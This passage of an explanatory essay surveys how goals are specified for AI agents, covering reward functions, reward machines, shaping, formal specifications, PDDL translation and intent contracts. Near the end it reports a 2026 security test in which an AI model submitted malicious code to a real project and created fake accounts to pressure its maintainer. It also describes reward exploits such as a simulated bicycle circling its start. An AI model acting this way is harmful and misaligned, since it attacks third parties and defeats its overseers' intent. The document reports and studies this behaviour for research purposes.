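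The same paper also gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function, or establishes that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm uses how often each policy visits each state to express the requirements as linear inequalities, then solves them. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both, so a reward designed around one timetable may be wrong for the next.

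### Adding memory with a reward machine

The same-company request becomes easy once something remembers the first booking. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose a finite automaton for this, like the one that checked for approval before purchase, except that it also gives out rewards. Each booking moves the machine to a new state and determines the reward:

| Machine state | Agent books with X | Agent books with Y |
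|---|---|---|
| Nothing booked | Move to "X first", reward 0 | Move to "Y first", reward 0 |
| X first | Finish, reward 1 | Finish, reward 0 |
| Y first | Finish, reward 0 | Finish, reward 1 |

XX and YY now earn 1 point before discounting, and the mixed bookings earn none. The proof no longer applies, because returning with X earns a different reward after X than after Y. The agent's policy must depend on both the machine's state and the environment's. The reward is Markov again when the two states are combined, so standard learning methods work.

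A reward machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It cannot count without limit, so it cannot reward a traveller for using X and Y equally often over an unlimited number of trips.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. Programmers write most reward functions, but the agent normally sees only the resulting numbers. In one of their examples, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. An ordinary learner that enters the office without coffee learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. An agent that can read the machine works out what the same move would have earned if it had been carrying coffee, so it also learns the way to the office.

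Another remedy is to use several rewards at once, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies. According to Bowling and colleagues, several rewards can express strictly more than a single Markov reward. For the two companies, one reward could give +1 for going out with X and −1 for coming back with X, and a second could give the opposite. If neither undiscounted total may fall below zero, only XX and YY are allowed. This needs no memory, but the agent has to follow a rule about two totals instead of maximising one number.

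### When a suitable reward exists

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible histories with a probability for each. Their theorem says that a Markov reward can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, and the fifth is new:

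| Axiom | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | The traveller has never compared A, B and C |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in a circle | A group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects does not change which is better | An employer limits the average price of trips |
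| Continuity | If x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y | The traveller accepts no risk at all to the Thursday ticket |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Both journeys must be with the same company |

The theorem lets the discount factor vary from one experience to another. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs.

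Under the fifth axiom, a first step can weaken or erase a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it. The same-company request violates this axiom. Returning with X is better after going out with X, and returning with Y is better after going out with Y, so at least one first step reverses the order. If preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

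Completeness is a problem for the original Lyon request. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means accepting that no goal contains incomparable values. A reward function, like LPP, can only rank A, B and C or make them tie.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, three colleagues choosing between journeys A, B and C might rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C and higher for C than for A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a similar cycle to show that a reward fitted to pooled preferences can fail however much detail it takes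 into account.

A limit on average spending can break independence. Suppose an employer wants the most comfortable trips whose average price is at most 400 euros. A plain trip for 300 euros is better than a luxurious one for 500, which exceeds the limit. But if each has an even chance of being replaced by the same 100-euro trip, the average prices fall to 200 and 300 euros. Both are within the limit, so the option with the luxurious trip is better. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example, from problems in which the agent maximises one total while keeping others within limits.

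The traveller's own hard constraints conflict with continuity. Under the points above, C earns 19. Another plan might satisfy all three preferences and earn 22, but carry a 10 per cent chance of losing the Thursday ticket, which would reduce the score to 0. Its expected score would be 19.8, so the agent would choose it over C. Raising the 10 points for an acceptable trip to 100 lowers the highest risk the agent will take from about 14 per cent to about 3 per cent, but no finite number lowers it to zero. A traveller who insisted on zero risk might be unable to buy anything, since almost any purchase carries some risk of a booking error. Some risk has to be acceptable, but the reward function sets the level through a ratio of points that perhaps nobody has worked out.

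### Bonuses for progress

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task is easy to understand but hard to learn from, because an agent acting at random may never reach the goal. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. These added rewards can change which policy is best.

Klassen (2016) gives an example with a bicycle on a road in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forwards and back, and doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal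 but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to take the 3 points away again for every move back. Going forwards and back then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

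F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent adds up these extra rewards with discounting, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is zero when the task ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

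For the trip, suppose that holding a ticket has a potential of 3 and holding none has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, buying a ticket earns an extra 2.7 points and returning it loses 3. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7 and cancels the gain. If the agent instead received a plain bonus for each purchase, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by buying and returning refundable tickets.

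Ng and colleagues also prove that the rule is necessary. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Abel and Ho illustrate the rule with a runner training for a marathon. If the runner wants only to improve on the previous day's time, they do best by alternating good days with bad ones. To avoid this, the runner must dislike slipping back as much as they enjoy improving.

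The ideal potential for each state is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from it, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent. A rough estimate can still help. For an agent crossing a grid in which one move in five goes in a random direction, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically from the reward machine.

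### Comparing goal languages

Markov rewards remain popular despite their limits because they are easy to compute with. They suit dynamic programming, which finds the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so a program need not examine every whole trajectory. Abel and Ho compare eleven ways of stating goals by what they allow a program to do and what they can express:

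| Goal language | What the agent aims for | Dynamic programming? | More expressive than Markov reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Highest expected discounted total | Yes | – |
| Average reward | Highest average per step in the long run | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive | A high total, allowing for how much it may vary | Yes | Yes |
| Distributional | Highest expected total, while tracking all possible totals | Yes, and helps generalisation | No |
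| Constrained | Highest total with other totals kept within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic | Several totals in strict order of importance | No | Yes |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Unknown | Yes |
| Blackwell optimal | The best policy for every discount factor close enough to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| First-order logic | A state that meets a condition, as in basic PDDL | Yes | No |
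| Temporal logic | A trajectory that meets a condition | Yes | Yes, including order in time |
| Reward programs | A high score from a program that examines behaviour | Varies | Yes, including time and combinations of goals |

The table helps readers find a language with a particular feature, but some of its categories are broad. Abel and Ho say that temporal logic is as expressive as regular expressions, and they cite work on reward machines for this. Reward machines are that expressive, but temporal logic on finite traces is slightly less so.

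The Lyon request involves several rows of the table. The spending limit resembles a constrained goal, and protecting the Thursday ticket needs temporal logic. A traveller who ranked the three wishes would have a lexicographic goal, the only kind in the table that rules out dynamic programming. Reward programs can combine all of these, but they make it harder to predict how easily an agent can compute with the result.

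### Goals as programs that produce a score

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked in *Goals as reward-producing programs* whether such programs could capture goals that people invent. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with scoring rules. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a language based on PDDL. Each program has one section describing how to play and another for scoring, and a computer can run it on a record of someone's behaviour.

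In a simplified notation of this kind, the Lyon request might become:

```lisp
(if (and (at-meeting-by 9:00)
         (<= spent 400)
         (always (ticket thursday-train)))
    (+ 10 (* 5 by-train) (* 4 slept-at-home) (* 3 left-after-six))
    0)
```

Each of the three wishes has the value 1 if the plan meets it and 0 if not. The scores are the same as before, but a reader can now see which conditions are compulsory and change one without recalculating the rest.

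The games had many parts in common. When the researchers ignored which objects were involved, the five most frequent structures, mostly about throwing a ball into something, made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences. But half of the 126 structures appeared only once. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk, which is a goal with two constraints that apply throughout.

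Davidson and colleagues then built a program that generated new games by altering and recombining pieces of existing ones, guided by a measure of how human each result looked. They asked 100 people to rate real and generated games without telling them which were which, and collected 892 sets of ratings. Generated games of the same general type as a participant's game scored about as well as the real ones on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. Generated games of a type no participant had invented scored about 1.4 points lower than real games on a five-point scale of human-likeness. Some had rules with no apparent purpose, such as one that multiplied the score by 0.4.

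The study shows that programs can represent a wide range of concrete goals, but not that people can write those programs themselves. Davidson and colleagues did all the translating into programs, and they left out six games as unclear and two as too complex. They had also told participants to include a scoring system, so the results are not evidence that people naturally think of goals as scores. They acknowledge that it is not obvious what program would represent "I want to do well in school".

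### Whether people can write and read rewards

The reward hypothesis concerns whether a suitable reward exists. A designer also has to find it, and experiments suggest that this is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new total reward for every clip. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards and measured how often the agents touched down on the landing pad.

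Five participants had only this information, and their agents succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The first group changed their weights an average of 50 times, and the second group 44 times. The sample is too small to show how much the score helped, but it is hard to dismiss the fact that four of the five specialists without it produced rewards that almost never worked.

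The agreement score compares how the reward and the expert order pairs of trajectories. If there are no ties, it is the fraction of pairs they order the same way minus the fraction they order in opposite ways. It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

It is also hard to tell from a finished reward function what behaviour it will produce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for a simple simulated world. Seeing the agreement score made them 41 per cent more likely to choose one that produced good behaviour, and 82 per cent preferred having the score.

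An example in the same paper suggests why the numbers are hard to judge. A self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards favour driving over staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in ten, because the expected total is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Driving and staying parked break even when the car crashes on one trip in six. Few people would approve that crash rate if they saw it written down, but the three rewards look cautious and don't make it obvious.

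Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defining every goal as reward maximisation is not enough for people who must specify goals to machines. The evidence supports them and is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, because a reward can exist without anyone being able to write it down. Abel and colleagues treat reward as a way for Alice to convey her task to Bob, rather than as the definition of the task. This suggests a sensible division of labour: people could state goals in a form they can check, and a program could turn these into rewards for the agent to learn from.

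*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes such a process for people without technical training. The process starts from a task in ordinary language, helps the user identify their basic objectives and ways to measure them, and then sets the weights by asking the user to compare outcomes. The Lyon traveller would only have to say which of two journeys they would rather take, not decide whether a night at home is worth 4 points.

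## Turning ordinary language into checkable statements

Most people give an agent its task in ordinary language, which someone or something has to translate before a planner or a monitor can use it. The translator has to settle any question the words leave open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks a language model to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the programmer may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

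A typical model writes code for the first reading. If the programmer meant the second, the code still runs and returns a plausible list. Two assertions would expose the mistake:

```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list, so 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because of the 2. The second line requires the result to include every such number. Together they determine which numbers belong in the result, but not their order or how often each appears, so 4, 3, 1 and even 1, 1, 3, 4 pass.

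Lahiri calls this kind of translation "intent formalization". It matters more now that many programmers accept AI-written code without reading it. The translation can be partial, since a few checks on the points a model is most likely to misread may be more useful than a complete translation that takes days to write.

### From single tests to complete specifications

Lahiri arranges checkable statements in a range, from those that cover a few cases to those that cover everything a program should do. The Lyon trip could use any of them:

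| Form | How a program checks it | Example for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tries one case with a known answer | Given the six options, the agent must not choose F |
| Code contract | Evaluates a condition every time the code runs | Before each purchase, total spending including this ticket is at most 400 euros |
| Logical contract | Proves a condition for every possible input before the code runs | Whatever the timetable, the booking program never spends more than 400 euros |
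| Domain-specific language | Generates correct code from a complete description | A notation for trips, from which a compiler produces the booking program |

Tests and code contracts work in any common programming language. Logical contracts need a language with its own proof checker, such as Dafny or Verus. An author can also combine the forms, using a few tests to find mistakes in a contract.

3DGen is an example of the approach in the last row. Its AI agents read the prose standards that define network message formats and rewrite them as formal descriptions in a specialised language. A compiler then turns each description into code that reads such messages, with a proof that the code matches the description. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced code for 20 standard formats. If the agents misread a sentence in the standard, the proof will not reveal the error, because it covers only the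 match between the code and the formal description.

### Soundness and completeness

A program can check code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. Lahiri proposes judging whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects all incorrect behaviour. For the Lyon trip, a sound specification accepts A, B and C, and a complete one rejects D, E and F. A specification that contains only the deadline and the price limit is sound but incomplete, because it accepts F. One that also requires the train is unsound, because it rejects A.

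Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, turned this idea into an automatic measurement that uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, a program alters each correct output and calculates the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

One specification in the test set came from GPT-4 and described a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeated elements. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but an empty list satisfies it whatever the two lists contain. The corrected version also requires every element that is in both lists to be in the result. The difference is easy to see with the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4:

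| Result | Correct? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification rejects two of these four wrong results, so its completeness on this small sample is 50 per cent. The empty list passes for the same reason an agent can meet both of the traveller's hard constraints by booking nothing. Both specifications list what the answer must not contain, so an empty answer satisfies them.

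The score depends on which wrong answers the program tries. If it only added extra numbers to the correct result, the original specification would score 100 per cent. Lahiri acknowledges that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Even so, the automatic check found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

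### How well language models write specifications

The first evidence that language models can write useful specifications came from models that are now old. Lahiri describes a 2024 study in which models turned ordinary-language descriptions of functions into postconditions, which are conditions on a function's output. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, the postconditions caught one bug in eight. Daikon, a well-known tool that infers conditions from program runs, had missed some of these bugs. GPT-4's postconditions were considerably sounder and more complete than those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama.

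Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, set newer models a harder test. They took 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and asked each model to write two formal conditions for each problem. One had to define which inputs are valid, and the other which outputs are correct. Competitors on the site try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, and the researchers used these attempts as test cases along with the official ones. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case, and there were more than 200 cases per problem on average. (Agarwal and colleagues use the words "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri.)

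Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Three models with downloadable weights passed on 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. Many of their specifications did not compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus. The leading companies have released stronger models since the test in May 2026.

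Many of the failures were specifications that accepted too much. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether a specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent instead of 57.8. For example, a function might have to return the first position of a number in a sorted list. A condition that only requires the number to be at the returned position accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts later positions if the number is repeated.

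A model that can solve a problem in code may still write a wrong specification for it. The researchers looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output. The model solved 153 of them in Python. Unlike a program, which has to produce one right answer, a specification has to exclude all the wrong ones, including those its author never considered.

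Having a language model review the specifications did not catch all the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49 of them.

The essay *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* makes the related criticism that AI-written specifications tend to state obvious properties and miss subtle ones, such as those that rule out faults caused by two things happening at once or by events several steps apart. For the Lyon trip, "spend at most 400 euros" is obvious. A subtler condition is that the price the traveller approved must still be the price when the agent pays. An agent's work involves many such conditions, but Agarwal and colleagues' test hardly covers them because competition problems have one input and one output.

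### Asking the user about examples

When a request has two readings, a system can show the user a case where the readings lead to different results. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri and others developed, does this for code. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, and TiCoder picks tests that some candidates pass and others fail. The user says whether each test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't match the user's answer.

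In one example, the user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which rules out every program that keeps repeated elements. The request did not specify how to handle repeats, and the user settled this without reading any code.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. They were right 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent with it, and they found the work less demanding with it. The study dates from 2024 and used short, self-contained benchmark functions, so it is weak evidence for how much TiCoder would help on a large project with current models. But the request itself allows two readings of "shared elements", so even a better model would have to choose between them.

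The same method would help with the Lyon request. An agent could ask, "Is a 6:30 flight all right if you have to leave home at 4:45?" If the traveller says no, the agent learns that "leave" meant leaving home.

Prasad and colleagues at Brown University apply the idea to formal languages with PICK, the tool that asks users to judge runs in order to choose between temporal formulas. The researchers, whose tool is also the subject of the Brown PLT Blog's *Human Judgment as a Specification* (2026), argue that people would have to make these judgements even if language models were perfect. If someone asks for a pattern that matches the countries of North America, for example, even a perfect model couldn't determine whether they want the Caribbean included.

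They tested PICK on two other languages as well. Regular expressions describe patterns in text, and access-control rules determine who may do what with a file or a machine. One group of 50 people chose directly from a list of candidates. Two other groups of 50 judged examples, either with the list visible or without it. The table shows the percentage who reached the correct result:

| Task | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
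|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Names of variables | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to a grade book | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

On five of the seven tasks, at least one of the two versions of judging examples gave a statistically significant improvement. On the task about calendar dates, every candidate was wrong, so the correct result was to reject them all. Experience with regular expressions did not help much. None of the 13 people in the first group who regularly used them got both the dates and the words with a "b" right.

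For the access rules, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the first group to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. Anyone who rejects them all has to try again, but someone who picks a slightly wrong rule may not find out until the wrong person opens a file.

The novices who matched trained people on temporal logic were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 per cent for trained people in two earlier studies. The novices had an advantage, because their candidate formulas included the correct one, while the trained people had to write their own. On most tasks, at least a third of the people using PICK still got the wrong result, so a user's judgements can also misrepresent what the user wants.

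### Translating requests into planning languages

In most studies of translation into PDDL, the language model receives a file that defines the actions and has to write all or part of a second file, which holds the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

In *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024), Burns, Hughes and Sycara had GPT-4 translate comments on a plan into PDDL3 constraints. The plan was for clearing debris from a waterway after a disaster, and a typical comment was that a scout vessel should visit the endpoint only once. Across 277 comments, the resulting plan did what the comment asked only 32 per cent of the time. The researchers raised this to 48 per cent by adding a program that made small random changes to the constraints and kept the versions whose plans a neural network judged to fit the comment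 best. The network was right only about 75 per cent of the time in validation.

By 2025 models could translate short goals reliably. In the test by Balyo and colleagues where every model scored above 92 per cent, half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the available facts and objects, and the correct response was to say so. Most errors were in judging whether a goal could be expressed. Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that could not. These errors are hard to notice because the planner receives a valid goal and finds a plan for it. For example, if the traveller asked to arrive rested, a model might write `(at lyon-by-9)`, because the trip's PDDL file contains no fact about rest.

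Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, asked for the whole second file. They tested each model on sets of about 60 problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt, and allowed up to two repairs. The ranges in the table cover both kinds of prompt:

| Model | Classical problems: same meaning as the reference file | Problems with numbers or time: accepted by all automatic checks | Problems with numbers or time: exact match with the reference |
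|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The classical problems in this table come from Planetarium, a benchmark that can detect when two differently written files describe the same problem. No such comparison was available for problems with numbers or time, so the true accuracy on those problems is uncertain. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because two files can differ and still allow the same plans. For example, if one file for the Lyon trip gave a price for the Thursday ticket and another did not, the two would not match, even though the ticket is not on sale and both files allow the same plans.

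The automatic checks are too lenient. To pass, a file had to be well formed and lead to a valid plan, and a language model had to judge that it matched the description. If a translator wrote a budget of 4,000 euros instead of 400, only the language model's check could catch the error. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand, they agreed with the language model's verdict on 13. The model had accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the description.

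The descriptions in these tests were also structured much like PDDL and stated every object and starting fact. A request like the Lyon traveller's leaves the agent to find most of these itself.

A planner's error messages can help a model repair its file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, give the example of a delivery problem in which the model leaves out a road between two places. The planner finds no plan, and the model adds the missing road. But a system that stops once the planner finds a plan will also accept a road that doesn't exist. For example, if the Lyon traveller's request were impossible, the model's easiest repair would be to add a train that doesn't exist.

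Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to write PDDL. Before training, a planner could solve 9.7 per cent of the model's well-formed files. Training raised this to 80.1 per cent, and repairs added less than one percentage point. On delivery problems, the trained model with a planner succeeded 78 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, writing the plans themselves, succeeded 42 and 56 per cent of the time. But on a set of air-travel problems, Claude 4.6 succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the small model with a planner 99 per cent. A small model that translates problems for a planner can therefore outperform a much larger model on some problems, but the advantage varies and may shrink as models get better at planning.

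### Treating hard constraints and preferences differently

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, describe a system that translates only the user's hard constraints into logic. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce each constraint, but people did not know what number to choose. U-Define replaces it with two categories. In one example, a parent planning a family trip to Venice might require children to wear flotation devices in the water, and merely prefer adventurous outdoor activities. The system works as follows:

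1. The user writes each constraint in ordinary language and marks it as hard or soft.
2. A language model translates the hard constraints into temporal logic and then back into English, so that the user can accept or delete them.
3. Another language model writes three plans and translates each into a formal description.
4. A model checker, which is a program that tests a formal description against logical formulas, lists the hard constraints that each plan breaks.
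5. A language model gives each plan one to five stars for how well it meets the preferences, and explains the rating.
6. The user picks a plan and can change the constraints and ask for a revised version.

The system shows the plans with the fewest violations first, but it does not hide plans that break a hard constraint, so the user still has to reject them.

The model checker compares two translations, and a mistake in either can make its verdict wrong. In one case, the rule was that the cook must get a snack during cooking. The translator wrote that the cook must get a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would pass. Lee and colleagues report scores of 83 per cent for translated rules and 97 per cent for translated plans. These scores measure how similar the text is to a version written by hand, not how many translations were correct. In the notation that U-Define uses,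 "always" and "eventually" are the single letters G and F, so a formula with the wrong one would still score highly. (The researchers found no errors of that kind in the 36 rules they examined.)

Translating the formula back into English lets the user catch some mistakes. It works best when the error produces a noticeably different sentence. A traveller who reads "the Thursday ticket is valid" may not notice that "always" is missing.

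Twelve people used U-Define to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system more useful and satisfying than the version with no constraint categories and the version with only hard constraints. They needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full system than with the version that had only soft constraints, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

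Six participants were frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation, and one called this a deal-breaker. Another asked how a plan that broke hard constraints could receive five stars. Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, also tried the system on their own work. They relied mostly on hard constraints, such as budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft ones blank.

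U-Define used GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Both are several generations old, and a current model would probably translate the rules more accurately. But it would not make the checks faster, and each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from trying variations.

### Whether capable models still need formal statements

Language models now understand ordinary requests so well that translating them into formulas may seem unnecessary. Prose can also include things that a formula usually leaves out, especially the reason for a request. Suppose the Lyon traveller adds, "I'm presenting at nine and need to be rested." An agent that understands this has a reason to avoid a flight that means getting up at four, and to ask for instructions if the organiser moves the presentation online. The formula for departing after 6:00 covers neither case, and nobody could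 write a formula for every such case in advance.

A formal statement also takes effort to write and can be wrong. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* argues for wider use of unambiguous specification languages, with language models helping to interpret informal requirements. Some readers replied that a good specification language would become "just another programming language". This objection is serious for complete specifications, which can be as long and as hard to get right as the program they describe, but it is much weaker for the two assertions about duplicates.

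The case for formal statements is that they make an agent's actions easier to check after the model has read the request. Once somebody has written the 400-euro limit as a condition on total spending, a simple program can test every purchase against it and will give the same result each time. If the limit is left in prose, a person or another language model has to judge each purchase. Language models approved about a quarter of the wrong specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' test, and agreed with people on barely half of the files that Rosa and colleagues inspected.

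Better models strengthen the case for both ordinary language and formal statements. A model that translates a request correctly almost every time has also understood it, so the user has less reason to fear a misreading. But the same model can produce a formal version with very little effort, giving the user an independent check on the agent's behaviour. For the Lyon trip, it is sensible to keep both forms, which a structured record of intent can hold together. The spending limit and the protected bookings should have a formal version because they are easy to test and mistakes with them would be serious. The reason for the trip is more useful in the traveller's own words.

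Checking is more valuable for long requests, because each additional statement is another chance for error. The classical problems in Rosa and colleagues' study had about 13 starting facts and five goal conditions on average. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1-mini's score of 27 per cent would mean getting each of those 18 statements right about 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's lowest score, 93 per cent, would mean about 99.6 per cent per statement. On the same assumption, an agent that followed each instruction 99 per cent of the time would follow every instruction in a list of 20 about 82 per cent of the time, and every instruction in a list of 100 about 37 per cent of the time.

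The travel-planning agents in *TravelEval* and in the test by Qi and colleagues were still some way below that level. A formal check would help an agent find and correct a violation of a stated requirement before it bought anything, but it could not catch a need that neither the traveller nor the translator had written down.

### Understanding a statement and following it

An agent can also understand a statement and still act against it. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model in replays that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately,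 the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

Better translation would not have prevented this, since the model could already identify what was wrong with the attack. Similarly, an agent given `(always (ticket thursday-train))` in its instructions can swap the ticket just as easily as one given the traveller's sentence. The formula makes a difference only if a monitor can block the swap.

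## Combining goals, limits and authority in one record

Even a reliable monitor enforces only the conditions it is given. Suppose the Lyon agent has a perfect statement of the goal, the hard constraints and the preferences, and chooses train C. It may have found the 05:10 departure in a timetable that the railway replaced last week, or bought the ticket from a reseller that gives no refunds. It may also have paid the 140 euros without asking, although a spending ceiling alone does not authorise that. None of this breaks a clause of the request, but the traveller could reasonably complain about all of it.

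The notations described so far can express some of the missing conditions, such as approval before purchase. But a planning file lists facts such as `(on-sale train-c)` without their source or age, so a planner cannot reject one that is out of date.

### Four contracts

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose putting goals, limits and authority into one record that people can inspect before the agent acts. They note that words alone do not determine an action. "Notify the customer" can mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it, so they describe an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. An agent may have permission to draft an email but not to send it, even though the text is the same.

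The record has four parts, which Armesto and Kolb call the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional contracts. In plainer words, they cover meaning, evidence, method and authority:

| Contract | What it settles | A gap in the Lyon trip | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What counts as success and what to do about ambiguity | "Leave" could mean leaving home or the train's departure | Ask the traveller |
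| Evidence | Which sources count, how recent they must be, and which one wins in a conflict | The timetable is a week old | Look up the current one |
| Method | Which tools and steps to use, when to stop and how to undo a step | The booking site has no way to release a held seat | Use an approved site that has one |
| Authority | What the agent may do alone, who approves the rest and what it must log | Nobody has said whether the agent may pay | Ask for permission |

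Armesto and Kolb define the gap in a contract as the probability that it is not specified well enough for the action in question:

C = 1 − Pr(the contract is specified well enough)

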